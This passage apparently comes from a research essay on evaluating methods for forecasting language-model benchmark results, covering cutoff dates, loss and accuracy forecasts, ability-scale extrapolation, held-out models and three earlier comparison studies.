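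The forecaster would choose a cutoff date and use only results from before it. The accuracy forecast needs a separate level for each model family, since a weaker version would make the other methods look better than they are. The loss forecast would require carefully trained small models. Lourie and colleagues reduced the squared error of their loss predictions by 98% just by lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run. For the first ability scale, the forecaster would have to estimate item difficulties only from models released before the cutoff. For the second, the forecaster would extrapolate each of the 18 ADeLe abilities and combine the extrapolated values with the items' ratings.

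The methods also need the same information about the target model, so forecasts based on its compute should be compared separately from those based on some of its benchmark scores. Larger models from known families and models trained in a new way should also be scored separately, because an average over both could hide a failure like the one on Qwen3. The study would need many held-out models, because twelve benchmark results for one model are not independent tests.

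Testers also need to decide in advance which measure of success a method should predict. For seven weak models on HLE, the ranking by average accuracy had almost no relation to the ranking by how many questions each model solved at least once in 50 attempts, so a method that predicted one ranking perfectly would look useless if tested on the other.

Three studies have each run part of this comparison. Cai and colleagues compared accuracy with skills estimated from many models' results, and accuracy gave better forecasts on average. *Hinted Scaling Laws* found that accuracy with hints gave better forecasts than plain accuracy or loss. In Truong and colleagues' tests, forecasts based on ability were at least as good as a two-step forecast on most benchmarks. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. None of them included demand-based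 ability, and Zhou and colleagues held out items and benchmarks, not models, in their own prediction tests.
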